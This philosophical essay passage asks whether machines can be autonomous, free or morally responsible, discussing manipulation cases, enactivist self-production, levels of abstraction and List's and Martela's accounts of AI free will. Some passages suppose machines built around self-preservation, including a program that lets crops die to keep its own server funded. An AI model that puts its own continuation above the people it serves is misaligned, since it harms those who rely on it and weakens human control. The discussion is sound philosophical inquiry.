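Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses another of Mele's cases to look for the difference. Diana knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up to have excellent self-control, thinks the matter over rationally and does what Diana planned.

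Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is responsible. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think that only an agent's present makeup matters, so they would hold both Ernie and the brainwashed Beth responsible. John Martin Fischer thinks that responsibility requires the right kind of history, but that Ernie has it. Gudmunsen reports that even Mele expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible. Unlike Beth, whose brainwashers overrode her existing values, Ernie had no values for Diana to override.

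This is a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, because a robot's history is more like Ernie's than Beth's. They can reply that the robot is like the devil's creature, which can't shed the values it started with. But then the obstacle to autonomy is that the robot can't change its values, and a robot that could revise them would be no worse off than Ernie.

Fischer's own theory, which he developed with Mark Ravizza, makes responsibility depend on guidance control. An agent has guidance control over an action if the action comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. To make the mechanism its own, the agent has to accept responsibility for the actions it produces. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies this theory to autonomous systems, especially weapons, and concludes that they can't satisfy either condition. In her view,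 they can't recognise people as equals who may demand reasons from them.

That objection concerns what machines can do, not where they came from. If a machine could give and accept reasons as Battaglia requires, having designers would not obviously disqualify it. Fischer considered a man, Plum, whom neuroscientists program at the start of his life to reason selfishly, which leads him to commit a murder later. Fischer wrote that the programming does not imply that Plum's mechanisms aren't his own.

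Gudmunsen disagrees about Ernie and Plum, and proposes that what separates them from ordinary people is that an action isn't autonomous if its causal source is another agent's action. The causal source of an action is the earlier cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When someone decides to go home, their decision is normally the source of their going, because they would have stayed if they had decided to stay. Parents don't pick their child's genes, so conceiving the child isn't the source of what it later does. Upbringing may be the source of some habits and tastes, but rarely of most of a person's actions, unless the person grew up in something like a cult. A machine, by contrast, usually has no evolved drives to compete with its designers' influence.

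This classifies most people correctly, but it has an odd consequence. Mele imagined an electrical field that accidentally changed someone in the same way the brainwashers changed Beth. Gudmunsen accepts that a Beth altered by the field would meet the history condition, even though all her thoughts would match those of the brainwashed Beth. It is hard to see why she should be more open to blame than the brainwashed Beth just because nobody planned the change.

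Real designers may also fail to be the causal source of what their machines do. Diana would have chosen different atoms if the ones she chose had led Ernie to do something else. The developers of the irrigation program, however, wanted healthy crops, and the program produced a catalogue of moths. Its own reasoning probably predicts its behaviour much better than anything the developers did. Gudmunsen argues that even if a designer means to create a free agent, every detail of what the agent does can be traced to the act of design. But a person's actions can be traced to their conception in the same way, and Gudmunsen rightly doesn't count that against the person.

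### Evolved machines

Gudmunsen concludes that most designed machines can't be responsible, but that evolved ones might be. Their builders would set up a population of simple artificial organisms, let it evolve and interfere as little as possible. The survivors' behaviour would then come from a blind process, as much human behaviour does. Choosing a machine's desires at random would be less promising. If the machine drew them from a list, whoever wrote the list would still have too much influence, and desires generated entirely at random would probably not produce a coherent agent.

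Evolving a moral agent would be difficult, since only one species on Earth has developed the concepts that Gudmunsen thinks morality needs. Builders might have to supply some of what evolution didn't, which could reintroduce their influence. Existing training methods that engineers call evolutionary don't qualify, because the engineers' choices still explain the result better than evolution does.

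Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi rejects the idea, arguing that an evolved machine derives its agency from whoever directs the evolution. Dog breeding supports this argument. Gudmunsen treats dogs as probably designed, because breeders chose which animals to mate over many generations. So an evolved machine would escape the objection only if nobody selected its predecessors for their usefulness.

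Even an undirected process could give a machine drives it couldn't get rid of. A man who can't resist sugar doesn't become freer by learning that natural selection gave him the craving. An evolved machine has no designer who might share the blame for its actions, but that doesn't settle whether the machine deserves any. In a later article, *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories constrain their designers much more than others.

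### Outgrowing one's first values

Courtenage argues that a machine that programs itself couldn't leave its designers' values behind, because it would have to use its original design to decide what to change. Adding randomness wouldn't free it from those values either, since the designers would have put the randomness there and programmed the machine to act on it.

The same difficulty arises for any being that is supposed to have made itself:

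1. To choose a value for a reason, an agent needs an earlier value to judge by.
2. If the agent also chose the earlier value for a reason, it needed a still earlier one, and so on.
3. No agent has existed long enough to make infinitely many choices.
4. So every agent that chooses values for reasons started with at least one value that it didn't choose for a reason.

The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. The regress applies to people as well as machines, because a person's choices trace back to genes and early upbringing just as a machine's trace back to its first design. Anyone who thinks people can be responsible must therefore think that responsibility requires less than self-creation, and can't fairly hold machines to a higher standard.

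An agent can also come to reject its first values by following them. Suppose parents raise their daughter to obey them above all else, and tell her to read widely. She reads because she values obedience, and her reading eventually convinces her that obedience is a poor reason for doing anything. A machine could likewise use its original design to reach conclusions that its designers would have hated.

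It is more reasonable to require that the agent has had a fair chance to reconsider its original values. It must be able to find out what they are, treat objections to them as reasons, and change them as a result, and nobody may have fixed the outcome in advance. Hakli and Mäkelä quote a close definition by Gerald Dworkin, on which autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. But a fair chance requires time as well as a capacity, so the agent's history still matters to whether it is autonomous.

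It also explains much of what seems wrong in Beth's case. Suppose that on the morning after the brainwashing she steals a colleague's draft so that she can publish faster. Most of the blame belongs to the dean. If she does it ten years later, after her old friends have argued with her about her new life and she has thought hard about their objections, it seems much fairer to blame her. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, who invented Plum, thinks it makes no difference whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the crime. He is right that time alone is not enough. If the brainwashers made sure that Beth would always reject her friends' objections, ten years of arguing gave her no real chance to change her mind.

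A machine could meet this demand in principle, even if engineers designed all of it. A copy switched on yesterday would be like Beth on the first morning. A machine that had worked for years, remembered people's objections to its values and had changed some of those values would be more like Ann.

Present language models mostly fall short. Because a model's parameters are fixed, if a user talks it out of one of its values, the change normally doesn't last into the next conversation. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Claude helps to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses, and so can affect them. But the data is meant to make those versions more like what the constitution describes, so the process isn't designed to let Claude reject the constitution.

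Courtenage allows that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but doesn't say how weak the design must be. Courtenage's example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from happy people. It may be better to ask whether the robot could stop caring about happiness if it found a good reason to, because how vague a goal is doesn't determine whether the robot can give it up.

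Designers have a motive not to allow this. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that even if people managed to create artificial moral agents, nothing would guarantee that the agents' values matched ours, especially if they were autonomous. A farmer who buys an irrigation program, for example, wants to know that its goal will still be irrigation next year.

### Machines that want to serve

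Designers might prefer a machine that could do almost anything but wanted only to serve. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building such machines, against an early consensus that using intelligent robots as unpaid labour would be a new form of slavery. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems gained moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

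Like Beth, a willing servant gets to do what it most wants, but it never had another life, whereas Beth lost one she had chosen. Gudmunsen discusses Bartek Chomanski's argument that the makers are at fault. They give the servant such a strong desire to serve that hardly any other life is open to it, and they ignore its ability to reason about how to live. Chomanski calls this manipulative, even if the servant counts as autonomous on some theories.

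Whether the servant can do wrong is a separate question from whether its makers wrong it, which depends on whether it is a moral patient. Suppose a robot butler loves its work, and its employer asks it to burn a will so that a niece won't inherit. If the butler understands what this would do to the niece and can refuse, it is to blame for agreeing, even though its makers chose its vocation. But if the makers made its wish to please outweigh every other reason it could have, the blame belongs to them and the employer.

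## Whether keeping itself running gives a machine interests of its own

The tyre robot, the willing servant and the irrigation program all got their first goals from somebody else. A bacterium has no designer, but it seems to have a goal anyway, because it will die if it doesn't feed. Some biologists and philosophers think agency begins with needs like this. Their work offers the best defence of the energy condition, because a machine that had to keep itself running might have goals that didn't come from its makers.

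### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The idea that a thing gains interests by keeping itself running owes a great deal to the philosopher Hans Jonas. An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep replacing the matter it consists of to stay alive. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organisation, in which a network of processes makes the network's own parts, and named it autopoiesis, or self-production. Later writers, including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, added that such a system's activity is good or bad depending on whether it helps the system continue to exist.

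The standard example is a bacterium in water that contains more sugar in one direction than in the other. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use it to show how a goal could arise without a designer:

1. Chemical reactions inside the bacterium produce its parts, including the membrane around it.
2. The membrane holds the reacting molecules together. Without it the reactions would stop, and without the reactions nothing would repair the membrane.
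3. The network needs certain things in order to continue, so some features of its surroundings matter to it. Sugar keeps it going, and a poison that breaks down the membrane would end it.
4. The bacterium senses whether the sugar is increasing and adjusts how often its flagella, the filaments that drive it, change their direction of rotation. It turns less often while the sugar is increasing, so it tends to end up where there is more.
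5. The sugar that it absorbs feeds the reactions that built the membrane and the flagella.

The bacterium's own chemistry makes sugar good for it; nobody gave it the goal of finding sugar. It can fail to find any, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. None of this requires the bacterium to understand anything. It registers only that a quantity is rising or falling, not that it is moving through space.

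Self-production alone doesn't explain all of this. Di Paolo, in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), argued that the original theory also needed adaptivity, which lets an organism regulate itself with respect to the conditions it needs to survive. A cell that just kept producing itself until something killed it would be alive, but it would do nothing about a falling sugar supply. Barandiaran and Moreno think adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the rest of the metabolism.

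Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde call a self-producing system autonomous because it generates both a self and norms. This differs from using the word to mean independence or, as philosophers do, self-government by principles. A bacterium can be autonomous in their sense even though it constantly needs supplies from outside and accepts no principles.

### Three requirements for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed existing definitions of an agent and found that they share the idea of a system doing something by itself according to goals or norms. They derived three requirements for agency from this idea, which they consider each necessary and together sufficient.

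The first condition for agency is individuality, which means that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. Someone can call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but that person groups them only for convenience. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

The second requirement is interactional asymmetry, meaning that the agent is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. The third is normativity, meaning that the agent must regulate this interaction by norms that come from its own organisation.

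One way of understanding asymmetry would help the energy condition a great deal. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and others have suggested that a system acts when it gathers and channels the energy for what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject this because of gliding birds. The wind does most of the work of carrying a gliding bird, but the bird is still flying somewhere. They also compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls off it. Gravity dominates both descents, and only the dive is an action. They describe the difference with three equations:

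dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that constrain how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each influence the other. In the third, the agent's own state changes p, one part of Q, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles change p by moving the diver from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then causes the descent. So even on a biological account of agency, something can act while using very little of its own energy.

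The first three verdicts below are Barandiaran and colleagues' own, and the last two apply their requirements to machines.

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norms | Acting as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium seeking sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that recharges itself | No | Yes | No | No |
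| Program that pays for its server | Doubtful | Largely | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The verdicts concern particular interactions. The kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, but it is when it pounces on her tail.

### Refuelling and self-production

A warehouse robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20% is the active source of the trip. But its parts form a unit because a factory bolted them together, and its designers chose the 20%. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that satisfies only norms imposed from outside, such as a function someone else has fixed, isn't a proper model of agency.

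Another difference is that the robot's electricity moves its wheels but doesn't make or mend them, while the bacterium uses sugar to build the parts that find sugar. The formal definition in *Defining Agency* requires a network in which every process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. A robot with a flat battery still has its wheels and arm, and somebody can charge it next month. Its joints will eventually rust, but charging it doesn't prevent or repair the rust. A starved bacterium falls apart because the activity that held it together has stopped.

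On this view, the difference matters because it determines why a system takes in energy. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which takes an engineering approach, treats energy and maintenance as things an agent needs in order to pursue its goals, not as goals in themselves. It describes a delivery robot that notices other machines and human supervisors losing confidence in it and sets itself the goal of regaining it. The robot needs their trust to do its job, just as it needs a charged battery. A bacterium, by contrast, seeks sugar only to stay in existence, and its existence serves no further purpose.

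Some living things can be stopped and restarted. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, and a dried-out tardigrade can revive in water. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whom the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist quotes, was therefore putting it slightly too strongly when he said that an animal is like a flame because nobody can stop it, examine the parts and start it again, as they could with a machine. What each does after restarting is more revealing, because an embryo resumes building itself while a warehouse robot resumes moving boxes.

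The moth program is a harder case. Its translation work pays for the server, the server runs the program, and the program does the translation work. Each process would stop without the others, so together they look quite like the network in the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require the processes to be chemical, and their examples include social habits. The developers didn't invent the program's need for money either, since a hosting company will cut off any customer who doesn't pay. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more artificial threat, a designer's rule that an agent with an empty budget counts as dead.

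But earning money keeps the program running and doesn't produce its code, which could sit unchanged in a backup for years if the program missed a payment. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find a similar problem with ChatGPT. They argue that a language model isn't the product of its own activity and isn't at risk of degrading if it performs badly. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the system, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. They conclude that language models fail the requirements of individuality and normativity. The models also partly fail the requirement of asymmetry because they wait for a prompt, although memory and tools let a model's output shape what it does later.

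Self-programming could strengthen the case that the moth program has interests of its own. Suppose its code stopped working whenever the hosting company updated its systems, and the program kept repairing itself so that it could go on earning. It would then produce some of its own parts and pay for the rest. Self-programming and an energy supply of its own look more significant together than separately, because together they begin to resemble self-production. The program would still depend on engineers to replace its failed disks, but every organism depends on things it doesn't make.

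### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose building deliberately vulnerable machines whose overall goal is self-preservation, based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal states within limits that allow it to live. The machines would draw on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials, and they cite work on artificial skin that can locate damage and electronics that heal themselves. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that, on this reasoning, a robot that could sense a threat to its own existence would have to develop feelings to guide it to safety. Man and Damasio suggest that such a machine might come to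 care about what it does and cope better with changing environments.

A sensor that detects damage isn't enough to give a machine a stake in avoiding it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between a system evaluating its own performance and having its own standards of success. Much of AI does neither, particularly systems that learn from labeled examples. A robot with sensitive skin could evaluate its own condition, but the standard might still be a pressure limit set by an engineer. Man and Damasio's own historical example, the homeostat built by the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, could restore its own stability to some extent, but it presumably had no stake in being stable.

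A robot that grew new skin from material it had gathered would have a better claim to having interests of its own. If a bad enough tear stopped it from gathering, and so from healing, the limit on safe pressure would come from how its body worked rather than a setting. Its designers would have planned all this, but that needn't matter on the biological view. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would need sugar as much as any other bacterium. This partly answers Hakli and Mäkelä's objection that engineers supply a robot's values, because engineers could design a body without separately deciding what would be good for it. Still, an engineer who wanted an obedient robot could design one that needed something only its owner could provide.

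*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a range of positions on how much like an organism a machine would have to be. Strict enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the activity by which living things sustain themselves, tie autonomy to metabolism and tend to deny that any current machine is autonomous. Others accept artificial forms of self-maintenance that don't copy metabolism. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, look for control, prediction and continuing self-regulation, all of which software might have.

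In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) acknowledge that AI systems are physical things that need energy and have to get rid of waste. But they think only self-producing life can be conscious, so switching off a machine that begs to stay on does it no harm. Their argument depends on a form of idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter, which most people who find the bacterium example persuasive needn't accept.

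### Goals that don't serve survival

People often act against their own survival. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and it would be strange to call her goal a malfunction. Some bacteria destroy themselves when a virus infects them, which protects their neighbours. If staying in existence were the source of every norm, all of this behaviour would count as failure.

Barandiaran and colleagues avoid part of this objection by allowing norms to come from other things that sustain themselves, such as habits. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits could be a higher form of identity than the organism's. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that asserts its identity through action. They say, for example, that they struggle to write their sentences correctly because they identify as philosophers. On this account, the hunger striker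 lets her body fail to remain the person she has become.

This fits some sacrifices better than others. A father who runs into a burning house wants his daughter to live, and probably isn't trying to maintain his identity as a father. Habits can also sustain themselves without being good for anyone. Each cigarette makes the next one more likely, but the smoker may want to quit. To govern themselves, smokers have to decide which habits to endorse, and the fact that a habit sustains itself doesn't help them decide.

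It is also doubtful that a being must be vulnerable to have goals. If a woman woke up to find that nothing could injure her and that she would never again need food or sleep, she would still want her son to pass his exams. Someone who thinks goals require vulnerability could reply that she learned to care about things while she was vulnerable. That may be how people come to have goals, but it doesn't show that software must acquire them in the same way. The moth program looks for gaps in its catalogue and changes its plans to fill them, so it seems to have a goal, at least in a thin sense, even if nothing bad will happen to it when a moth goes unrecorded.

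Some theorists doubt that even a bacterium has purposes. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with Maturana's original theory and considers whether attributing purpose and value to simple organisms reflects a human bias. Maturana thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of a living thing and play no part in how it works. A candle flame shows why someone might agree with him. The flame sustains itself, because its heat vaporises wax, which burns and produces more heat, but blowing it out isn't bad for the flame. Defenders of the enactive approach can answer that a flame doesn't regulate itself as a bacterium does, since it never adjusts what it does to get more wax.

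That is a real difference, but it may not be enough to give the bacterium interests that anyone ought to respect. People kill huge numbers of bacteria when they wash their hands and don't think they have wronged any of them. In a weak sense, something is in a system's interest if it helps the system to continue. In a stronger sense, a being has interests only if things can go well or badly from its own point of view, which Formosa and colleagues think requires consciousness. Self-production gives a system interests in the weak sense. Jonas thought it gave organisms interests in the stronger sense too, because they select some things and avoid others, and he believed they could do this only if they in some way felt the effects of their surroundings. But chemistry seems enough to explain how a bacterium selects sugar, without assuming that it feels anything.

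### From having a stake to being responsible

A bacterium maintains itself, but nobody blames it for causing pneumonia. *A Matter of Time* (2026) denies that fragile self-maintenance is enough even for agency in a strong sense. It accepts that a self-maintaining system can succeed or fail, but points out that such a system may only be restoring itself after disturbances. An agent in the strong sense adjusts its behaviour to events that haven't happened yet. The moth program may do better than the bacterium by this standard because it can plan next year's catalogue, although it is much worse at producing itself.

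*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from the simplest cells to human beings. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of energy but can set millions of people moving towards another country, while pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. Barandiaran thinks this gap needs to be explained in terms of reasons, in a broad sense that includes the cues that make birds migrate. He adds that a proper treatment of free will and responsibility would require a much longer discussion.

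The biological account improves the argument from self-programming, an independent energy supply and goals of one's own. It replaces the energy condition with a more plausible one, self-production. The patient on life support is no longer a counterexample, because her body keeps making and repairing itself wherever her oxygen comes from. The account also describes how a being could have a goal that nobody gave it. Luck and d'Inverno's tyre robot had no such goal, because its motivations were built in.

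But a goal of one's own can be entirely selfish. If running the sprinklers used up money that the moth program needed for its server, a stake in its own survival would give it another reason to let the crops die. To be a moral agent, it would also have to see the families' losses as a reason to keep the water on. It could then sacrifice itself by spending its last funds on the families' water and shutting down. This would be a sacrifice because the program needs its server, but that need wouldn't explain why the program chose to help the families.

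## Tests of agency based on behaviour and explanation

On the biological view, a bacterium is an agent because of how its chemistry keeps it in existence. Most tests of agency for machines are based instead on what a system does, or on whether people can explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent. The moth program has a much better chance of passing these tests, since it plans its catalogue, pays its bills and works around problems.

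### Agents and ordinary programs

By the mid-1990s programmers were calling many kinds of software "agents". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, asked how an agent differs from any other program. They compared about ten definitions and found no agreement. One textbook's definition required only that an agent sense and act, so every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

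Their own definition is narrower. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because the payslips it prints don't normally change the data it receives next month. It also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as someone types may pass. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sense is vision is not an agent in a dark room.

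Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as part of a system's "own agenda", so a thermostat qualifies as an agent, as does a bacterium. They accept this as a risk of proposing any definition, and suggest picking out more useful groups of agents by adding requirements such as learning. An LLM agent qualifies easily, since the results of each search it runs become part of what it reads next. The definition separates agents from payroll programs quite well, but it counts thermostats and surgeons alike as agents.

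### One machine at two levels of description

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three criteria for agency that a simple thermostat would fail. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is a choice of variables to observe.

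Suppose a hospital pump learns how much painkiller to give. A nurse observes the dose and the patient's pain score, from 0 to 10. The pump's engineer also observes the clock signals the pump receives and its records of earlier patients.

| | Nurse's level | Engineer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes: a higher score raises the dose | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes: the dose falls at night although the score stays the same | No: a clock signal lowers the dose |
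| Adaptable | Yes: a score of 6 leads to 4 mg on day 1 and 5 mg on day 30 | No: the same formula is working from longer records |
| Agent | Yes | No |

To describe the pump, the nurse needs a rule that changes from day to day, so that a score of 6 gives f₁(6) = 4 on day 1 and f₃₀(6) = 5 on day 30. The engineer needs only one fixed rule, F(score, time, records). Both descriptions are correct, but the pump counts as an agent only under the nurse's description.

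Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on the variables an observer has chosen. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the hospital's limit is 10 mg in four hours and the pump gives 12, the pump is an agent that has done evil at the nurse's level, but at the engineer's level it isn't an agent and the overdose is a malfunction.

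A more detailed description would also make the nurse count as not adaptable. If she becomes more generous with painkillers after a bad night on the ward, a complete account of her brain might explain this by fixed physical laws acting on a changed brain. So unless nobody is an agent, some levels of description must be better than others for deciding who is one, and the three criteria don't determine which.

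The choice of level also matters for blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. An engineer shouldn't be able to escape blame for the overdose by adopting the nurse's description, because the engineer had a fuller one and could have used it to foresee what the pump would do.

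The threshold is a crude measure of morality. A pump that gives one overdose in a million counts as evil, while one that leaves every patient in pain counts as good if it stays under the limit. Neither pump can understand what the limit is for. Floridi and Sanders intend this. They call their subject "mind-less morality" and separate it from responsibility, so a pump can be evil without being to blame. Their moral agents are sources of good or harm, which may include animals and organisations. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) suggests that more moral agency probably occurs among governments, companies and other groups than in the lives of millions of individuals. This is plausible as a claim about how much good and harm groups do, but it doesn't show that any of them can act for moral reasons.

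### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests choosing the level that explains and predicts best. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the electricity in its circuits (the physical stance) or by working through its code. In practice they ask what a player who wanted to win would do in its position, which is the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, and nobody needs to find a further ingredient inside it.

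*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) builds on this idea but allows for a more cautious version, in which the success of explanations that mention beliefs and desires can be evidence that a system is an agent without being what makes it one. In the same way, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

List thinks that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

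1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't meet them. A competent adult who signs a contract normally does.

Whether a language model meets the first condition is controversial. Sceptics say that it only produces statistically likely text, and point out that it may contradict itself when a user rewords a question. List replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help a person get from Prague to Toronto, so training could produce something that works as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann regard this as largely an empirical matter. Gurnee and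 Tegmark (2023), whom List also cites, found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompt changed, and that some individual neurons reliably encoded coordinates. These results are evidence that models have something like a map, but showing that they have desires would require separate evidence.

List sets two conditions for causal control. If someone votes by raising their arm, they wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote, and they would still have raised it if they had had that intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of their neurons is too specific to meet the first condition, because a slightly different pattern of firing could have led to the same vote. To test the moth program, researchers could replace its interest in moths with an interest in beetles and see whether it starts a catalogue of beetles.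 They could then move it to another server and see whether it carries on.

### How a deterministic program could have alternatives

An ordinary computer program seems unable to meet the second condition, because its exact state and inputs determine what it does next. Many philosophers would drop the condition. Almost 60% of those in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, and some compatibilists think that a free agent needs no alternatives. List keeps the condition and argues that a deterministic program can meet it.

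Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork in the road. In terms of its beliefs and goals, its state M is that it has two parcels left, wants to deliver them by noon and believes that both roads are open. Many different states of its circuits fit this description. Let m₁ and m₂ be two of them, and let a(m) be the action that circuit state m leads to:

a(m₁) = take the left road

a(m₂) = take the right road

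Given m₁, the robot can only go left. But M doesn't specify whether the circuits are in state m₁ or m₂. The actions possible at the level of choices are

{a(m) : m fits M} = {left, right}

The robot therefore has two possibilities at the level of beliefs and goals, but only one at the level of circuits. List thinks the level of beliefs and goals is the relevant one for free will, because we explain an agent's behaviour at that level. An economist who explains why a family bought rice assumes that the family could have bought pasta, and does not need to mention its neurons.

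A tossed coin also has alternatives in this sense, since the description "spinning in the air" covers some exact states that lead to heads and others that lead to tails. List can answer that a coin fails the first condition, because attributing beliefs to it doesn't better explain how it lands.

A harder problem concerns the robot's reasons. If it has no preference between the roads, the choice depends on some detail of its circuits that means nothing to it. If it prefers the left road, every circuit state that fits M may lead left, in which case the robot has only one option. *Choice Paralysis* (MacBride, 2023) quotes List's own worry that an action left undetermined by the agent's psychology would be a "fluke event". At the level of choices, the agent seems to have real alternatives mainly when it doesn't matter which one it takes.

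List answers that an agent can have an option that it will predictably reject. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List takes him to mean that he couldn't do otherwise without abandoning his values, and thinks he still had a choice. List's friends can also predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but the choice is his. This is a sensible account of having a choice, but it seems to depend more on which options are available than on the difference between circuits and beliefs.

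### Martela's two examples

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied these ideas to LLM agents in 2025. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his study's two examples: Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft.

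Martela concludes that both have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. He argues that people must assume the latest agents have free will in order to understand how these agents work and predict what they will do. If Voyager gathers wood, for instance, the natural explanation is that it wants a wooden tool and chose to make that first. Martela extends the conclusion to current LLM agents in general. He doesn't conclude that they are responsible for what they do, because he considers free will one of the key conditions for moral responsibility but not sufficient for it.

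The drone adds little evidence, because a fictional machine has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Voyager is a better example, and researchers could test the claim about it. They could give one group of people its goals and latest observations, give another group its code and the parameters of its language model, and ask both to predict its next hundred moves. The first group would almost certainly do better, but this would partly reflect people's inability to work through billions of parameters by hand rather than anything about Voyager.

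### Whether a useful explanation is enough

List denies free will to a chess computer and a thermostat because explanations that don't treat them as agents work just as well. He grants that an AI system may have free will if such explanations are "practically infeasible", which seems to make the answer depend on the tools people have. Suppose researchers invented an instrument that predicted Voyager's moves from its parameters faster than anyone could by thinking about its goals. If free will depended on which explanation people found most useful, Voyager would then lose its free will without playing any differently.

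A defender can reply that a brain scanner might predict every vote in a committee without showing that three members voted against a new car park because they all wanted to save the same tree. On this view, explanations in terms of goals describe a real pattern in behaviour, even when someone can predict that behaviour another way. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that agency depends on having no practical alternative to the intentional stance.

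Someone using the intentional stance can also detect real agency but attribute it to the wrong thing. A child watching a puppet show predicts the crocodile's behaviour well by supposing that it wants the sausages, but the beliefs and desires that explain the show are the puppeteer's. Sven Nyholm similarly thinks people should understand machines as partners in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List answers that a system may be an agent only while it is working on a task, as a hibernating animal's agency lies dormant until spring. This accounts for a machine that has to wait for a prompt, but to rule out a puppeteer, investigators would have to check whether the machine's behaviour depended on its own states or on somebody else's decisions while it worked.

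*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that responsibility requires. It holds that an agent has this kind of free will only if it can revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. It argues that no present AI system can do this, partly because the ability presupposes consciousness. It also warns that developers could avoid blame by pointing to their machines' free choices.

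List can accept much of this, because he too denies that free will is sufficient for responsibility. In his view, a responsible agent also needs moral cognition, which animals arguably lack. The disagreement is then partly about which capacity to call "free will". The warning about developers is fair, but it isn't a reason to deny that machines make choices. If a chef poisons a customer, the restaurant may still be to blame for hiring the chef, even if the chef acted freely. The proposed threshold may be too high if it requires an agent to be able to revise every ultimate end, since people can't do that either. A more plausible requirement is that an agent can reconsider some of its ends.

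MacBride objects that List's conditions don't determine what a system's beliefs and desires are about. A robot vacuum cleaner that seems to want a clean floor might instead want its dust sensor to read zero. MacBride argues that if nothing determines which it wants, such a system can't choose at all, because it has no definite desire by which to compare its options. MacBride thinks that only conscious experience can make the content of beliefs and desires definite.

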